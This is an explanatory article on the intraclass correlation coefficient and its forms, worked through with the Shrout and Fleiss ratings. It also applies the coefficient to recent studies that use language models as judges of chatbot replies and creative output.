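# Interrater reliability and the intraclass correlation: what values below 0.2 mean for evaluating subjective judgements

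## Ratings, raters and the parts of a score

Interrater reliability is the degree to which ratings by different people distinguish the same things in the same way. It matters wherever scores depend on judgement, such as when teachers mark essays, reviewers score grant proposals, or annotators grade a chatbot's replies. The thing being scored is a target, and the person or program scoring it is a rater. When the scores are numbers, the usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between targets. It normally falls between 0 and 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced it to study how closely siblings resemble one another, according to *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*, and psychologists later applied it to ratings.

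Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, worked through the calculation with four raters who each scored the same six targets:

| Target | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
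| Mean | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

Rater 1 averages 7.67 and rater 2 averages 2.50, so a target's score depends heavily on who gives it. But all four raters gave target 5 their highest or joint-highest score, which suggests that the ratings also carry some information about the targets. How much of the variation among these 24 ratings comes from the targets?

### The five parts of a rating

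The standard model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = grand mean + target effect + rater effect + rater-by-target interaction + momentary error

The grand mean is the average over all targets and raters, here 5.29. The target effect is the difference between a target's average and the grand mean. The rater effect is how strict or lenient a rater is across all targets. The interaction is a rater's stable tendency to score particular targets higher or lower than other raters do, after accounting for the rater's general strictness. For example, an examiner with ordinary standards might always mark essays with jokes in them generously. Momentary error is the part of a score that would change if the same rater scored the same target again, due to causes such as fatigue or a misread sentence.

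A target's true score is the grand mean plus the target effect, which is the mean score it would get from all the raters who might have rated it. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark call this the "universe score" in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*. A true score is an average opinion, so it is not necessarily correct. If every possible rater overrates long essays, their true scores will be too high.

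Rater 4 gave target 2 a rating of 2. Target 2's mean is 2.29 points below the grand mean and rater 4's mean is 1.38 above it, so those two effects predict a rating of 4.38. The actual rating is 2.38 points lower. The difference could be interaction, if rater 4 dislikes something about target 2 and would mark it down every time, or error, if rater 4 was careless for a minute. Because each rater rated each target only once, we can't separate interaction from error in this cell or any other.

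Having each rater score each target twice would separate momentary error from interaction. The differences between a rater's two scores for the same target would estimate the momentary error alone, and the rest of the discrepancy would be interaction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, makes the same point about test questions: a single answer isn't enough to distinguish a model's particular strength on that question from a lucky guess. However, Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, warn that people who rerate the same recordings after a short interval are likely to remember their first ratings, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

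Many studies collect one rating per rater and target, and their analyses combine the two parts. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call the sum "noise". The noise in a published ICC may therefore include stable differences in taste between raters as well as carelessness.

### From mean squares to the ICC

If the effects are independent of one another, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. The ICC is the targets' share of that total:

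ICC = V(target) ÷ [V(target) + V(rater) + V(interaction) + V(error)]

Some forms of the coefficient leave V(rater) out of the total because strictness that applies equally to every target does not affect comparisons between targets.

These variances can't be observed directly, so analysis of variance (ANOVA) estimates them from mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations free to vary. The mean square between targets is 11.24. It is the sum of the squared distances between the row means and the grand mean, multiplied by the number of raters (four) and divided by five, which is one less than the number of targets. The mean square between raters is calculated the same way from the column means, with the roles of targets and raters swapped, and is 32.49. The residual mean square is 1.02, which is the sum of the 24 squared leftovers, such as the 2.38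 points above, divided by 15 (five times three).

The mean square between targets cannot serve as the target variance as it stands. Even six identical targets would have different row means, because interaction and error would push them apart. The model gives the value that each mean square takes on average over many repetitions of such a study with randomly drawn raters, and solving those equations yields the variances:

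| Source | Mean square | Average value under the model | Estimated variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 11.24 | 4 V(target) + V(interaction) + V(error) | 2.56 | 29% |
| Raters | 32.49 | 6 V(rater) + V(interaction) + V(error) | 5.24 | 59% |
| Residual | 1.02 | V(interaction) + V(error) | 1.02 | 12% |

The target variance, for instance, is (11.24 − 1.02) ÷ 4. All four raters scored every target, so their strictness shifts every row mean by the same amount, and rater variance does not enter the first line.

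About 29 per cent of the variation comes from the targets, so the ICC(2,1) is 0.29. Leaving rater variance out of the total raises the share to 2.56 ÷ (2.56 + 1.02), or 0.71, which is the ICC(3,1). An ICC is very hard to interpret unless its form is reported, because different forms can give very different values for the same ratings. Shrout and Fleiss list six forms, which here range from 0.17 for ICC(1,1) to 0.91 for ICC(3,4), the reliability of the four raters' mean.

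The estimated ICC can also be negative, which happens whenever the mean square for noise exceeds the mean square between targets. Under the ICC(1,1) model the population value cannot be negative, so Liljequist and colleagues attribute a negative estimate to chance and consider it most likely when a study has few targets.

The ratio of variances above is also the correlation between the ratings that two randomly chosen raters give a randomly chosen target. The target effect is the only varying part that the two ratings share, so their covariance is V(target). Each rating has the total variance, so the product of their standard deviations is also the total variance. Dividing the covariance by that product gives the ratio. Shrout and Fleiss start from the correlation and derive the ratio. The correlation no longer equals the ratio when the raters are fixed, meaning that they are the only raters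 of interest. The model then forces the interactions for each target to sum to zero across the k raters, which lowers the covariance to V(target) − V(interaction) ÷ (k − 1), so even the population value of ICC(3,1) can be negative.

### Reliability, agreement and validity

Ratings are reliable if they distinguish the targets. They agree if the raters give the same numbers. They are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Any of these can fail while another holds, as some invented ratings of three essays show:

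| Case | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, but no agreement | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 7, 9 |
| Agreement to within a point, but not reliable | 4, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 4 |
| Reliable and in agreement, but not valid: the raters should be scoring the argument and both score length | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8 |

Tinsley and Weiss illustrated the distinction between reliability and agreement with larger made-up examples, in which three raters score ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale. In one example, the second rater always scores two points above the first, and the third two points above the second, so no two raters give any counsellor the same score. ICC(3,1), which ignores these differences in strictness, is 1.00. The one-way ICC(1,1), which counts them as error, is 0.18. ICC(2,1), which also counts them as error but estimates them separately, is 0.36. A coefficient below 0.2 can therefore occur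 even when raters see exactly the same differences between the targets.

In their opposite case, the ratings run only from 3 to 5. The three raters' scores differ by at most one point for seven of the ten counsellors and by at most two points for the other three. The ICC(3,1) calculated from these ratings is nevertheless about −0.08, although the article prints −.008. The counsellors' average ratings differ so little that even small disagreements between raters outweigh those differences. Tinsley and Weiss conclude that low reliability does not necessarily mean that raters disagree, and they ask researchers to report both reliability and agreement.

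Whether agreement or reliability matters more depends on how the scores will be used. A fixed pass mark needs agreement, since a candidate can otherwise fail because their examiner was strict. A ranking in which the same raters score everybody needs only reliability. Ten Hove and colleagues make this a formal step in choosing a coefficient, in which the researcher decides whether the inferences concern absolute scores or relative position.

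An ICC gives no direct evidence of validity. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly consistent but wrong. However, as ten Hove and colleagues note, reliability limits validity, because scores that consist mostly of noise cannot follow any quality closely. Stanford AIMS Lab goes further and holds that a procedure that gives different results every time it is used cannot be measuring anything. That is true when reliability is zero, but when it is slightly above zero, the scores still contain some signal, although their validity is tightly limited.

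### Pearson's r, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Studies of raters often report other coefficients beside the ICC or in place of it, and these are not interchangeable with it. Pearson's r standardizes each rater's scores before comparing them, so it ignores differences in both strictness and spread. If one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 4 and 6, r is 1.00 but ICC(3,1) is 0.80. Liljequist and colleagues describe the original ICC in terms of a scatter plot, where a high value requires points close to the line of equal ratings, whereas a high r requires only that they lie close to some rising straight line. In *Optical coherence tomography imaging device comparison study in papilloedema*, which compares two eye scanners, r for one measurement is .951 and the single-measures ICC for absolute agreement, computed by the ICC(2,1) formula, is .882. The lower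 95% confidence limit is .935 for r but .218 for the ICC. The two coefficients can also be close. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares mean human ratings of 300 samples of chatbot behaviour with mean ratings by language models. For deference, the trait with the weakest match, r is .14 and the ICC is .12. The paper does not specify which form of ICC it uses, so it is hard to tell what accounts for the small difference.

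Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort targets into categories. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so raters who agree on 70 per cent of targets when chance would give 50 per cent have a kappa of 0.40. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each category. Kappa allows these rates to differ between the two raters, but Krippendorff's alpha and several other coefficients do not, as *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) points out. Plain kappa gives no credit for a near miss, so it is poorly suited to numerical scores. Raters 1 and 4 in the opening table correlate at 0.75, but they give the same number only once in six, exactly the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is 0. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation*, another textbook chapter, prefers the ICC for quantitative measurements because two competent raters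 will rarely produce identical figures. Weighted kappa penalises small differences less. With squared distances as weights, it approximates an ICC for absolute agreement, since a constant gap between raters still lowers it.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and for numerical scores it uses squared differences, as the ICC does. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of language models as raters, notes that alpha does not generally follow from the variance model behind the ICC. In practice, alpha differs more from the averaged forms of the ICC, such as ICC(3,k), which describes the mean of k raters and ignores differences in their strictness. Alpha describes individual ratings and counts those differences as disagreement. On the Shrout and Fleiss table, alpha is 0.15 and ICC(3,4) is 0.91.

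## Choosing among the forms of the intraclass correlation

The six forms that Shrout and Fleiss list give values from 0.17 to 0.91 for the 24 ratings in the opening table. The right value depends on how the researcher assigned raters to targets and how the scores will be used. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, base the choice on four questions: whether the same raters scored every target, whether those raters are a sample from a larger group or the only ones of interest, whether later work will rely on one rater's score or on a mean, and whether differences in strictness between raters matter. Shrout and Fleiss ask only three, because they treat strictness and the sampling of raters as a single decision.

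According to *Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017), health researchers often give too little detail about the ICCs they report and seem to misunderstand how to select them.

### The six formulas

All six forms use the same few mean squares. For the Shrout and Fleiss ratings, with n = 6 targets and k = 4 raters, the mean square between targets (B) is 11.24, the mean square between raters (J) is 32.49 and the residual mean square (E) is 1.02. The mean square within targets (W), which pools J and E, is 6.26. The confidence intervals below come from the Stata manual entry for *icc*, which applies each model to the same ratings.

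| Form | Formula | Target variance | Noise variance | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | (B − W) ÷ [B + (k − 1)W] | 1.24 | 6.26 | 0.17 | −0.13 to 0.72 |
| ICC(2,1) | (B − E) ÷ [B + (k − 1)E + k(J − E)/n] | 2.56 | 6.26 | 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.76 |
| ICC(3,1) | (B − E) ÷ [B + (k − 1)E] | 2.56 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| ICC(1,4) | (B − W) ÷ B | 1.24 | 1.57 | 0.44 | −0.88 to 0.91 |
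| ICC(2,4) | (B − E) ÷ [B + (J − E)/n] | 2.56 | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| ICC(3,4) | (B − E) ÷ B | 2.56 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

Each value is the target variance divided by the sum of the target variance and the noise variance. The forms differ in which variance counts as noise and in whether it is divided by the number of raters. The one-way forms also estimate the target variance differently. The intervals are wide because there are only six targets.

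### Did the same raters score every target?

A one-way analysis suits a study in which each target has its own set of raters. Koo and Li give the example of a study across several medical centres, where distance prevents the same raters from seeing every patient. AgreeStat's chapter adds studies whose subjects are hard to recruit, so the researcher must use whichever raters are free when a subject arrives. A patient in such a study may score high because the doctors were lenient, and no calculation can separate that leniency from the patient's condition. The analysis therefore puts all disagreement about a target into one mean square, W. It has no consistency form, because consistency requires an estimate of each rater's strictness.

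If every rater scored every target, the analysis should be two-way. ICC(1,1) and ICC(2,1) both count differences in raters' strictness as error, but the first is 0.17 and the second 0.29 because ICC(1,1) uses a one-way formula, which is wrong for these ratings. The same four raters scored all six targets, so differences in their strictness did not push the targets' means apart. The one-way formula subtracts 6.26 from the mean square between targets as if they had.

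In a genuine one-way study with the same variances, differences in rater strictness would push the target means apart, and B would average about 16.5 instead of 11.24. The one-way formula would then give 0.29, the same as ICC(2,1). The error also changes the significance test. In Stata's output, the one-way test of whether the ICC is above zero gives p = 0.165, while the two-way test gives p < 0.001. Shrout and Fleiss consider this misuse more likely than the reverse, since a one-way study doesn't supply the mean squares that the two-way formulas need. An ICC(1,1) below 0.2 is therefore a reason to check whether the same raters scored every target.

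Many studies fall between the two designs: each rater scores several targets, but no rater scores them all. Ten Hove and colleagues call these designs incomplete and point out that earlier guidelines ignored them, although large observational studies often use them to share out the work. If the raters differ from target to target, strictness affects even the relative standing of the targets, because one target may get a harsher group than another. For the mean of k ratings, the noise variance is then

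q × V(rater) + [V(interaction) + V(error)] ÷ k

where q measures how little the groups of raters overlap. When every target has k ratings, q is 1/k minus the average, over all pairs of targets, of the number of raters they share divided by k². It is 0 if all targets have the same raters, which gives the noise in ICC(3,k), and 1/k if no two targets share a rater, which gives the noise in a one-way design. Ten Hove and colleagues write the resulting coefficient ICC(Q,k). Shrout and Fleiss have no equivalent.

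### Does strictness count as error?

ICC(2,1) is 0.29 and ICC(3,1) is 0.71 entirely because some raters score more strictly than others, and only ICC(2,1) includes the resulting rater variance of 5.24 as error.

An example that Stata takes from the psychologists McGraw and Wong shows how a difference between group averages affects consistency and absolute agreement. It uses the IQ scores of ten mothers and their biological children, who grew up in adoptive families. The scores vary equally within each group. ICC(3,1), which measures consistency, is 0.71 however far apart the two groups' averages are. The matching coefficient for absolute agreement is 0.72 when the children average 3 points more than their mothers, 0.62 at 9 points more and 0.49 at 15. The value of 0.72 is slightly above the consistency coefficient because a 3-point difference is smaller than noise alone would usually produce,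 which makes the estimated rater variance negative.

Differences in strictness between raters should count as error if they can change the outcome, as they can with a fixed pass mark. Ten Hove and colleagues describe a study of an instrument for assessing how well 29 trainee clinicians discuss future care with patients. In practice a single rater will score each trainee to determine whether their skills are sufficient. Ten Hove and colleagues therefore choose the single-measures coefficient for absolute agreement, ICC(2,1).

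The statistician John Bartko argued in 1976 that consistency is never an appropriate standard of reliability for raters. Shrout and Fleiss disagree, using the example of a study in which one rater or one panel does all the rating and the ratings are correlated with another variable. Adding two points to every rating would not change that correlation, so counting differences in strictness between raters as error would overstate how much unreliable ratings had weakened it.

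The later analysis can also remove differences in strictness between raters. Suppose the raters in a reliability study go on to score separate batches of new targets. If the researcher pools the scores, these differences add to the variation and ICC(2,1) applies. If the researcher instead analyses each rater's batch separately and combines the results, the differences no longer add to the variation and ICC(3,1) applies. Shrout and Fleiss suggest that a large gap between the two coefficients may be a reason to choose the separate analysis, even though it is more complicated and loses degrees of freedom.

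### One score or a mean?

Averaging over four raters divides the error variance by four, which raises single-measures ICCs of 0.17, 0.29 and 0.71 to average-measures ICCs of 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91. Researchers can calculate either form from the other, so the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to describe. Koo and Li base the choice on how people will take the measurement in practice. If one rater will do the scoring, the single-measures form is right even when the reliability study used several.

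Shrout and Fleiss use a 1972 study by Bayes to show how reporting only the reliability of a mean rating can mislead. The study related ratings of people's warmth to their nonverbal behaviour. Thirty observers rated 15 people, and the mean rating had a reliability of 0.90. Bayes correctly reported that value because the analysis used the means, but the conclusions were about how a single observer perceives warmth. Bayes did not report the reliability of a single observer's ratings, which was below 0.30. Shrout and Fleiss advise researchers to give both values when they analyse means but draw conclusions about single observers.

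Some studies use both kinds of score. In research on how parents encourage children to push their limits, the analysis used the mean of four raters' scores for about 20 per cent of the parents and a single rater's score for each of the rest. Ten Hove and colleagues handle this with the harmonic mean of the number of raters per target, which here is 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1), or about 1.2. An ICC(3,4) from the parents with four ratings would therefore greatly overstate the reliability of the scores in the full analysis.

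### Fixed raters, random raters and McGraw and Wong's ten forms

Shrout and Fleiss offer absolute agreement only with random raters and consistency only with fixed ones. In 1996 McGraw and Wong added the two missing combinations, which brought the number of forms to ten. They write A for absolute agreement and C for consistency:

| Raters | Strictness | One rater's score | Mean of k raters |
|---|---|---|---|
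| Different for each target | Counts | ICC(1) = ICC(1,1) | ICC(k) = ICC(1,k) |
| Same for all targets, random | Counts | ICC(A,1) = ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,k) = ICC(2,k) |
| Same for all targets, random | Ignored | ICC(C,1), same formula as ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,k), same formula as ICC(3,k) |
| Same for all targets, fixed | Counts | ICC(A,1), same formula as ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,k), same formula as ICC(2,k) |
| Same for all targets, fixed | Ignored | ICC(C,1) = ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,k) = ICC(3,k) |

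The ten forms need only six formulas, because switching between fixed and random raters while treating strictness the same way changes neither the estimate nor its confidence interval. Stata's output for the Shrout and Fleiss ratings confirms this. The switch does change the population to which the estimate applies. An estimate of 0.71 describes the consistency of raters in general if the raters are random, as far as these four represent them, but only the consistency of these four if the raters are fixed.

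### When ICC(3,k) is the right form

ICC(3,k) is the two-way mixed-effects, consistency, average-measures coefficient in McGraw and Wong's terms, which are used in software such as SPSS. "Mixed" means that the targets are random and the raters are fixed. This form is right when a fixed panel has rated every target, people will use the panel's mean as the score, and only the targets' relative standing matters.

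Suppose three reviewers each score the same 40 grant applications, and the funder pays for the ten with the highest means. A harsh reviewer lowers every mean by the same amount and changes no decision, so ICC(3,3) fits. If the funder instead rejected every application with a mean below 6, a harsh reviewer could cause some to be rejected, and the coefficient would need to treat differences in strictness as error, as ICC(2,3) does. If each application went to a different set of three reviewers from the funder's ten, the design would be incomplete and neither form would fit.

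Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the items in a questionnaire vary together. When raters take the place of items, it equals ICC(3,k), so a paper that reports Cronbach's alpha for its raters has reported an ICC(3,k). Krippendorff's alpha is a different coefficient.

ICC(3,k) is normally the largest of the six values, because it leaves out differences in raters' strictness and divides the remaining noise by the number of raters. If it is positive, another form can exceed it only when the raters' averages differ by less than noise alone would usually produce. So if a positive ICC(3,k) is below 0.2, changing to another form will rarely raise it. In the Shrout and Fleiss ratings, by contrast, only ICC(1,1) is below 0.2, and it comes from applying a one-way formula to a two-way design.

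ICC(3,k) has a problem when the raters really are fixed. Shrout and Fleiss recommend it only if the researcher can assume no rater-by-target interaction. If a panel is the only one of interest, its members' stable preferences are part of the opinion that the researcher wants to measure, and they would reappear if the panel scored the targets again. Only momentary error would change the panel's mean. The reliability of that mean is 1 − V(error) ÷ B, but E contains both interaction and error, and the researcher cannot separate them with only one rating per rater and target.

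For the Shrout and Fleiss ratings, the reliability is 0.91 if the residual is all momentary error and 1.00 if it is all interaction. ICC(3,4) equals the lower value, so it is a cautious estimate for a fixed panel and may be much too low for experts with strong, settled disagreements.

### The case against fixed raters

Koo and Li recommend the mixed-effects model when the raters in the study are the only ones of interest. They note that the result then can't be generalized to other raters, even similar ones, which is why studies of interrater reliability use the model less often. Ten Hove and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed.

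There are three arguments against treating raters as fixed. The first is that the raters in a study are hardly ever all the people who could have done the rating. The second is that treating raters as fixed requires every possible rater to score every target, and few studies have the time or money for that. The third is that an ICC is meant to generalize from a sample of raters to a population, and it is unclear what that would mean if the sample is already the whole population.

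They also consider two apparent exceptions. The US Supreme Court is a small and stable group of judges, but its membership changes, and other people could have been appointed. Two parents rating their own child are irreplaceable, but nobody wants to generalize from them to other raters, so interrater reliability is the wrong thing to calculate.

The practical disagreement concerns convenience samples, such as three colleagues who were available. Koo and Li ask whether the raters are a random sample from a larger population or a specific sample. A researcher who recruited colleagues would probably answer "specific" and choose the mixed-effects model. Ten Hove and colleagues reject that model for convenience samples. Anyone who repeated the study would recruit different people, so the original raters are still a sample from a larger group, although possibly an unrepresentative one.

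Ten Hove and colleagues have the better argument for most human ratings. Readers usually want to know whether the results depend on who did the rating, and a coefficient restricted to three named people doesn't measure that. Their third reason is less convincing, since a researcher could sensibly ask whether a fixed panel would give the same scores next month. But answering that question requires repeated ratings, which most studies don't collect.

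Treating the raters as random also removes the difficulty with interaction. The formula then correctly counts a preference peculiar to one rater as noise, because another rater wouldn't share it. The 0.91 for the Shrout and Fleiss ratings becomes an estimate of the correlation between these four raters' means and those of four others from the same population. A researcher can therefore keep the ICC(3,k) formula and treat the raters as random, provided the report says so. Shrout and Fleiss's notation reserves that formula for fixed raters, but the argument for ignoring strictness when only relative standing matters applies to random raters too.

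### Rotating evaluators and ICC(3,k)

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can judge interpretations of interviews. Five language models each wrote a one-sentence interpretation of every one of 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all the interpretations. Human evaluators scored 60 of them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

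There were four evaluators, and three of them scored each interpretation. Han and colleagues report these reliabilities:

| Criterion | ICC(3,1) | ICC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive accuracy | 0.545 | 0.782 |
| Nuance preservation | 0.492 | 0.744 |
| Interpretive coherence | 0.492 | 0.744 |

They say they chose ICC(3,k) because different evaluators scored each excerpt, but that is a reason against it, since this form requires the same raters throughout. Ten Hove and colleagues discuss an almost identical design, in which three of eight researchers coded each child's drawing of themselves with their teacher and the analysis used the mean rating. They select ICC(Q,k), the form for incomplete designs.

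Each evaluator scored 45 of the 60 interpretations, so each of the four possible trios scored 15. Two interpretations share three evaluators if the same trio scored them, and two otherwise. This makes q about 0.085, compared with 0.333 if no two interpretations had shared an evaluator. About a quarter of the variance from evaluator strictness that an absolute-agreement coefficient would count as noise should therefore be counted.

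Han and colleagues do not report the rater variance, but suppose that one evaluator's true consistency for accuracy is 0.545. If the rater variance equalled the residual variance, the reliability of the mean would be 0.74 instead of 0.78. If the rater variance were twice the target variance, as in the Shrout and Fleiss ratings, the reliability would be 0.69. Using the wrong form probably had a limited effect here, because the trios overlap so much.

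It is also unclear how Han and colleagues calculated the values. Stata's command, for example, drops any target that lacks a score from one of the raters, so with the four evaluators entered separately it would drop all 60 interpretations. A common workaround is to put each target's three scores in columns headed first, second and third. Each column would then mix scores from different evaluators, and some of the differences in strictness would end up in the residual. If they did this, the published coefficients are not pure measures of consistency and could be too low or too high.

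Han and colleagues ranked the five models by their average human score and by their average automated score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.60 (p = 0.28). Only the models' relative standing matters for that comparison. Each model's human average combines 36 scores across 12 interpretations, so its reliability isn't the same as the reliability of the mean score for one interpretation.

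They also report that the automated averages differed from the human ones by 0.91 points on average, after converting both to the same scale. A stricter panel would have changed this gap, but ICC(3,k) does not measure by how much.

Some of the largest disagreements on individual excerpts look like stable differences in standards. When one speaker exclaimed that something was "a lot", the human evaluators gave an average of 4.89 to an interpretation that described the speaker as astonished. The automated judge gave the same interpretation 2.00 for faithfulness because it added information the speaker had not stated. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in other excerpts, which suggests an interaction between judge and excerpt more than carelessness. Averaging more scores from the same judge would not remove these disagreements.

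### Language-model judges and clinical experts

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, report consistency and absolute agreement side by side. They collected 10,000 mental-health conversations, each with one human reply and nine replies from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four language models acting as judges scored the replies in 1,000 of these conversations from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. For each model judge, the researchers left out replies from its own model family.

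They report ICC(C,1) and ICC(A,1) with fixed raters, which use the formulas for ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1). Six of the 28 combinations of judge and attribute show the range of results:

| Judge | Attribute | Consistency, ICC(3,1) | Absolute agreement, ICC(2,1) formula | Judge's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Empathy | 0.84 | 0.29 | +0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Guidance | 0.85 | 0.48 | +0.77 |
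| o4-mini | Guidance | 0.95 | 0.79 | +0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Informativeness | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Relevance | 0.31 | 0.14 | +0.40 |
| o4-mini | Safety | 0.26 | 0.12 | +0.25 |

Consistency is higher than absolute agreement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Four of the absolute-agreement values are below 0.2, but none of the consistency values are. The gap usually comes from leniency. GPT-4o, for example, scores empathy 0.82 points higher than the experts do, while the experts' averages for the nine language models range only from 3.62 to 4.60. Leniency of that size matters little for ranking the models but a great deal for a rule such as "release the model only if it averages at least 4 for empathy".

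Badawi and colleagues suggest that calibration could correct this kind of bias, at least for attributes such as guidance. Subtracting a constant from the judge's scores works if the judge is equally generous to every target. That can't be quite true near the top of a five-point scale, where a reply the experts score at 4.6 can gain at most 0.4. ICC(C,1) ignores only constant differences, so it is not a measure of rank agreement unaffected by changes of scale, as they describe it. It falls if the judge uses a narrower range of scores than the experts do, even when both produce the same ranking.

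The high consistency values also need some caution. The targets included human-written replies, and the published averages imply that the experts gave these about 2.8 for empathy, well below the weakest language model. A judge could achieve much of the consistency just by rating the human replies lower, without ranking the language models well. This may be why the 95 per cent interval for GPT-4o's consistency on empathy is so wide, from 0.33 to 0.89. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the nine targets, and some samples leave out the human replies.

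It is reasonable to treat GPT-4o as a fixed rater, because a particular version may be the only judge that a developer plans to use. The three experts are better treated as random, because they stand in for clinicians in general and a different three might have given different scores. Badawi and colleagues treat the experts as a single fixed reference, so their coefficients do not measure how much the results depend on which clinicians took part.

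Finally, these are single-measures coefficients, but each score is itself an average over 1,000 conversations. They suit ranking chatbots by overall quality, but they greatly overstate how well a judge can score one reply. For informativeness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's consistency and absolute agreement are both 0.92. Yet the mean squared difference between its scores and the experts' on individual replies is 0.83, a typical gap of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

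## The reliability of one rater and of an average

Averaging the four raters' scores in the Shrout and Fleiss table raises the ICC from 0.71 to 0.91, although the raters agree no better than before. The mean is more reliable because some of the raters' errors cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, gives the improvement for any number of raters. It also works in reverse, so a reader can use the published reliability of a panel's mean to work out how reliable a typical member was.

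### The Spearman-Brown formula

Suppose k raters score every target and a researcher takes the mean. All k ratings of a target contain the same target effect, so averaging leaves V(target) unchanged. The noise differs from rater to rater. If it is independent between raters and equally large for each, the sum of k ratings has k times the noise variance of one rating. Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves V(noise) ÷ k. The reliability of the mean is therefore

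ρₖ = V(target) ÷ [V(target) + V(noise) ÷ k]

Let ρ₁ be the reliability of one rater, V(target) ÷ [V(target) + V(noise)]. Writing both variances as shares of their total gives the usual version of the formula:

ρₖ = kρ₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ₁]

The noise is whatever the chosen form of the ICC counts as error. The limits of a confidence interval convert the same way as the estimate.

The formula is easier to use as a ratio. Averaging the scores of k raters multiplies the ratio of target variance to noise variance by k. In the Shrout and Fleiss ratings, one rater's consistency corresponds to a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. Averaging four raters raises the ratio to about 10 to 1, which gives a consistency of 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91.

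Solving for ρ₁ gives the inverse:

ρ₁ = ρₖ ÷ [k − (k − 1)ρₖ]

With two raters this becomes ρ₂ ÷ (2 − ρ₂). *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) applies this formula to scores computed from AI models, with repeated training runs using different random seeds as the raters.

### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that added raters are like the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) projects the reliability of a panel of five language models from the average correlation between one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each of the other four. The paper treats the projection as an upper bound because the models come from different companies and are not really interchangeable. But the projection leaves out the six correlations among the other four models, so it could be too low or too high.

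Using correlations instead of ICCs also changes the result, usually only slightly. *CoEval* (2026), a system that ranks language models with a panel of other models as judges, gives the formula for ICC(3,k) but also applies Spearman-Brown to the mean correlation between judges. In the Shrout and Fleiss table, the mean correlation between raters is 0.76, which Spearman-Brown projects to 0.93 for four raters, while ICC(3,4) is 0.91. The projected value is higher because correlations are unaffected by differences in spread, and rater 4's scores are more spread out than the others'.

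Shared errors are a more serious problem. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that two judges can agree closely because they have the same bias. If every judge on a panel overrates long replies, their scores will correlate partly for that reason, and the formula will count the shared preference as target variance. Adding more judges of the same kind will raise the coefficient without reducing the bias.

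### How many raters a study needs

To find how many raters would bring the mean up to a desired reliability ρ*, solve the formula for k and round up:

k = [ρ* ÷ (1 − ρ*)] × [(1 − ρ₁) ÷ ρ₁]

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, used this rule to plan a study of how creatively language models draw. They wanted a reliability of at least 0.75. The table gives the number of raters per drawing that this requires, and the number that 0.90 would require:

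| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.75 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7 | 21 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.15 | 17 | 51 |
| 0.10 | 27 | 81 |
| 0.05 | 57 | 171 |

Raising the reliability of an average from 0.75 to 0.90 takes three times as many raters, whatever the reliability of a single rater. Raising a single rater's reliability from 0.05 to 0.10, perhaps with clearer instructions, cuts the number of raters needed for the same reliability of the average by about half.

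Nobody knows ρ₁ before collecting data, so Shrout and Fleiss recommend estimating it in a pilot study and putting the lower confidence limit into the formula. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender did this with 30 drawings. The pilot estimate for creativity was 0.33, which required seven raters, but the lower limit was 0.21, which required twelve, so they used twelve. In the full study, the mean of twelve ratings had a consistency of 0.80, which converts to 0.25 for one rater. With seven raters, it would have been only about 0.70.

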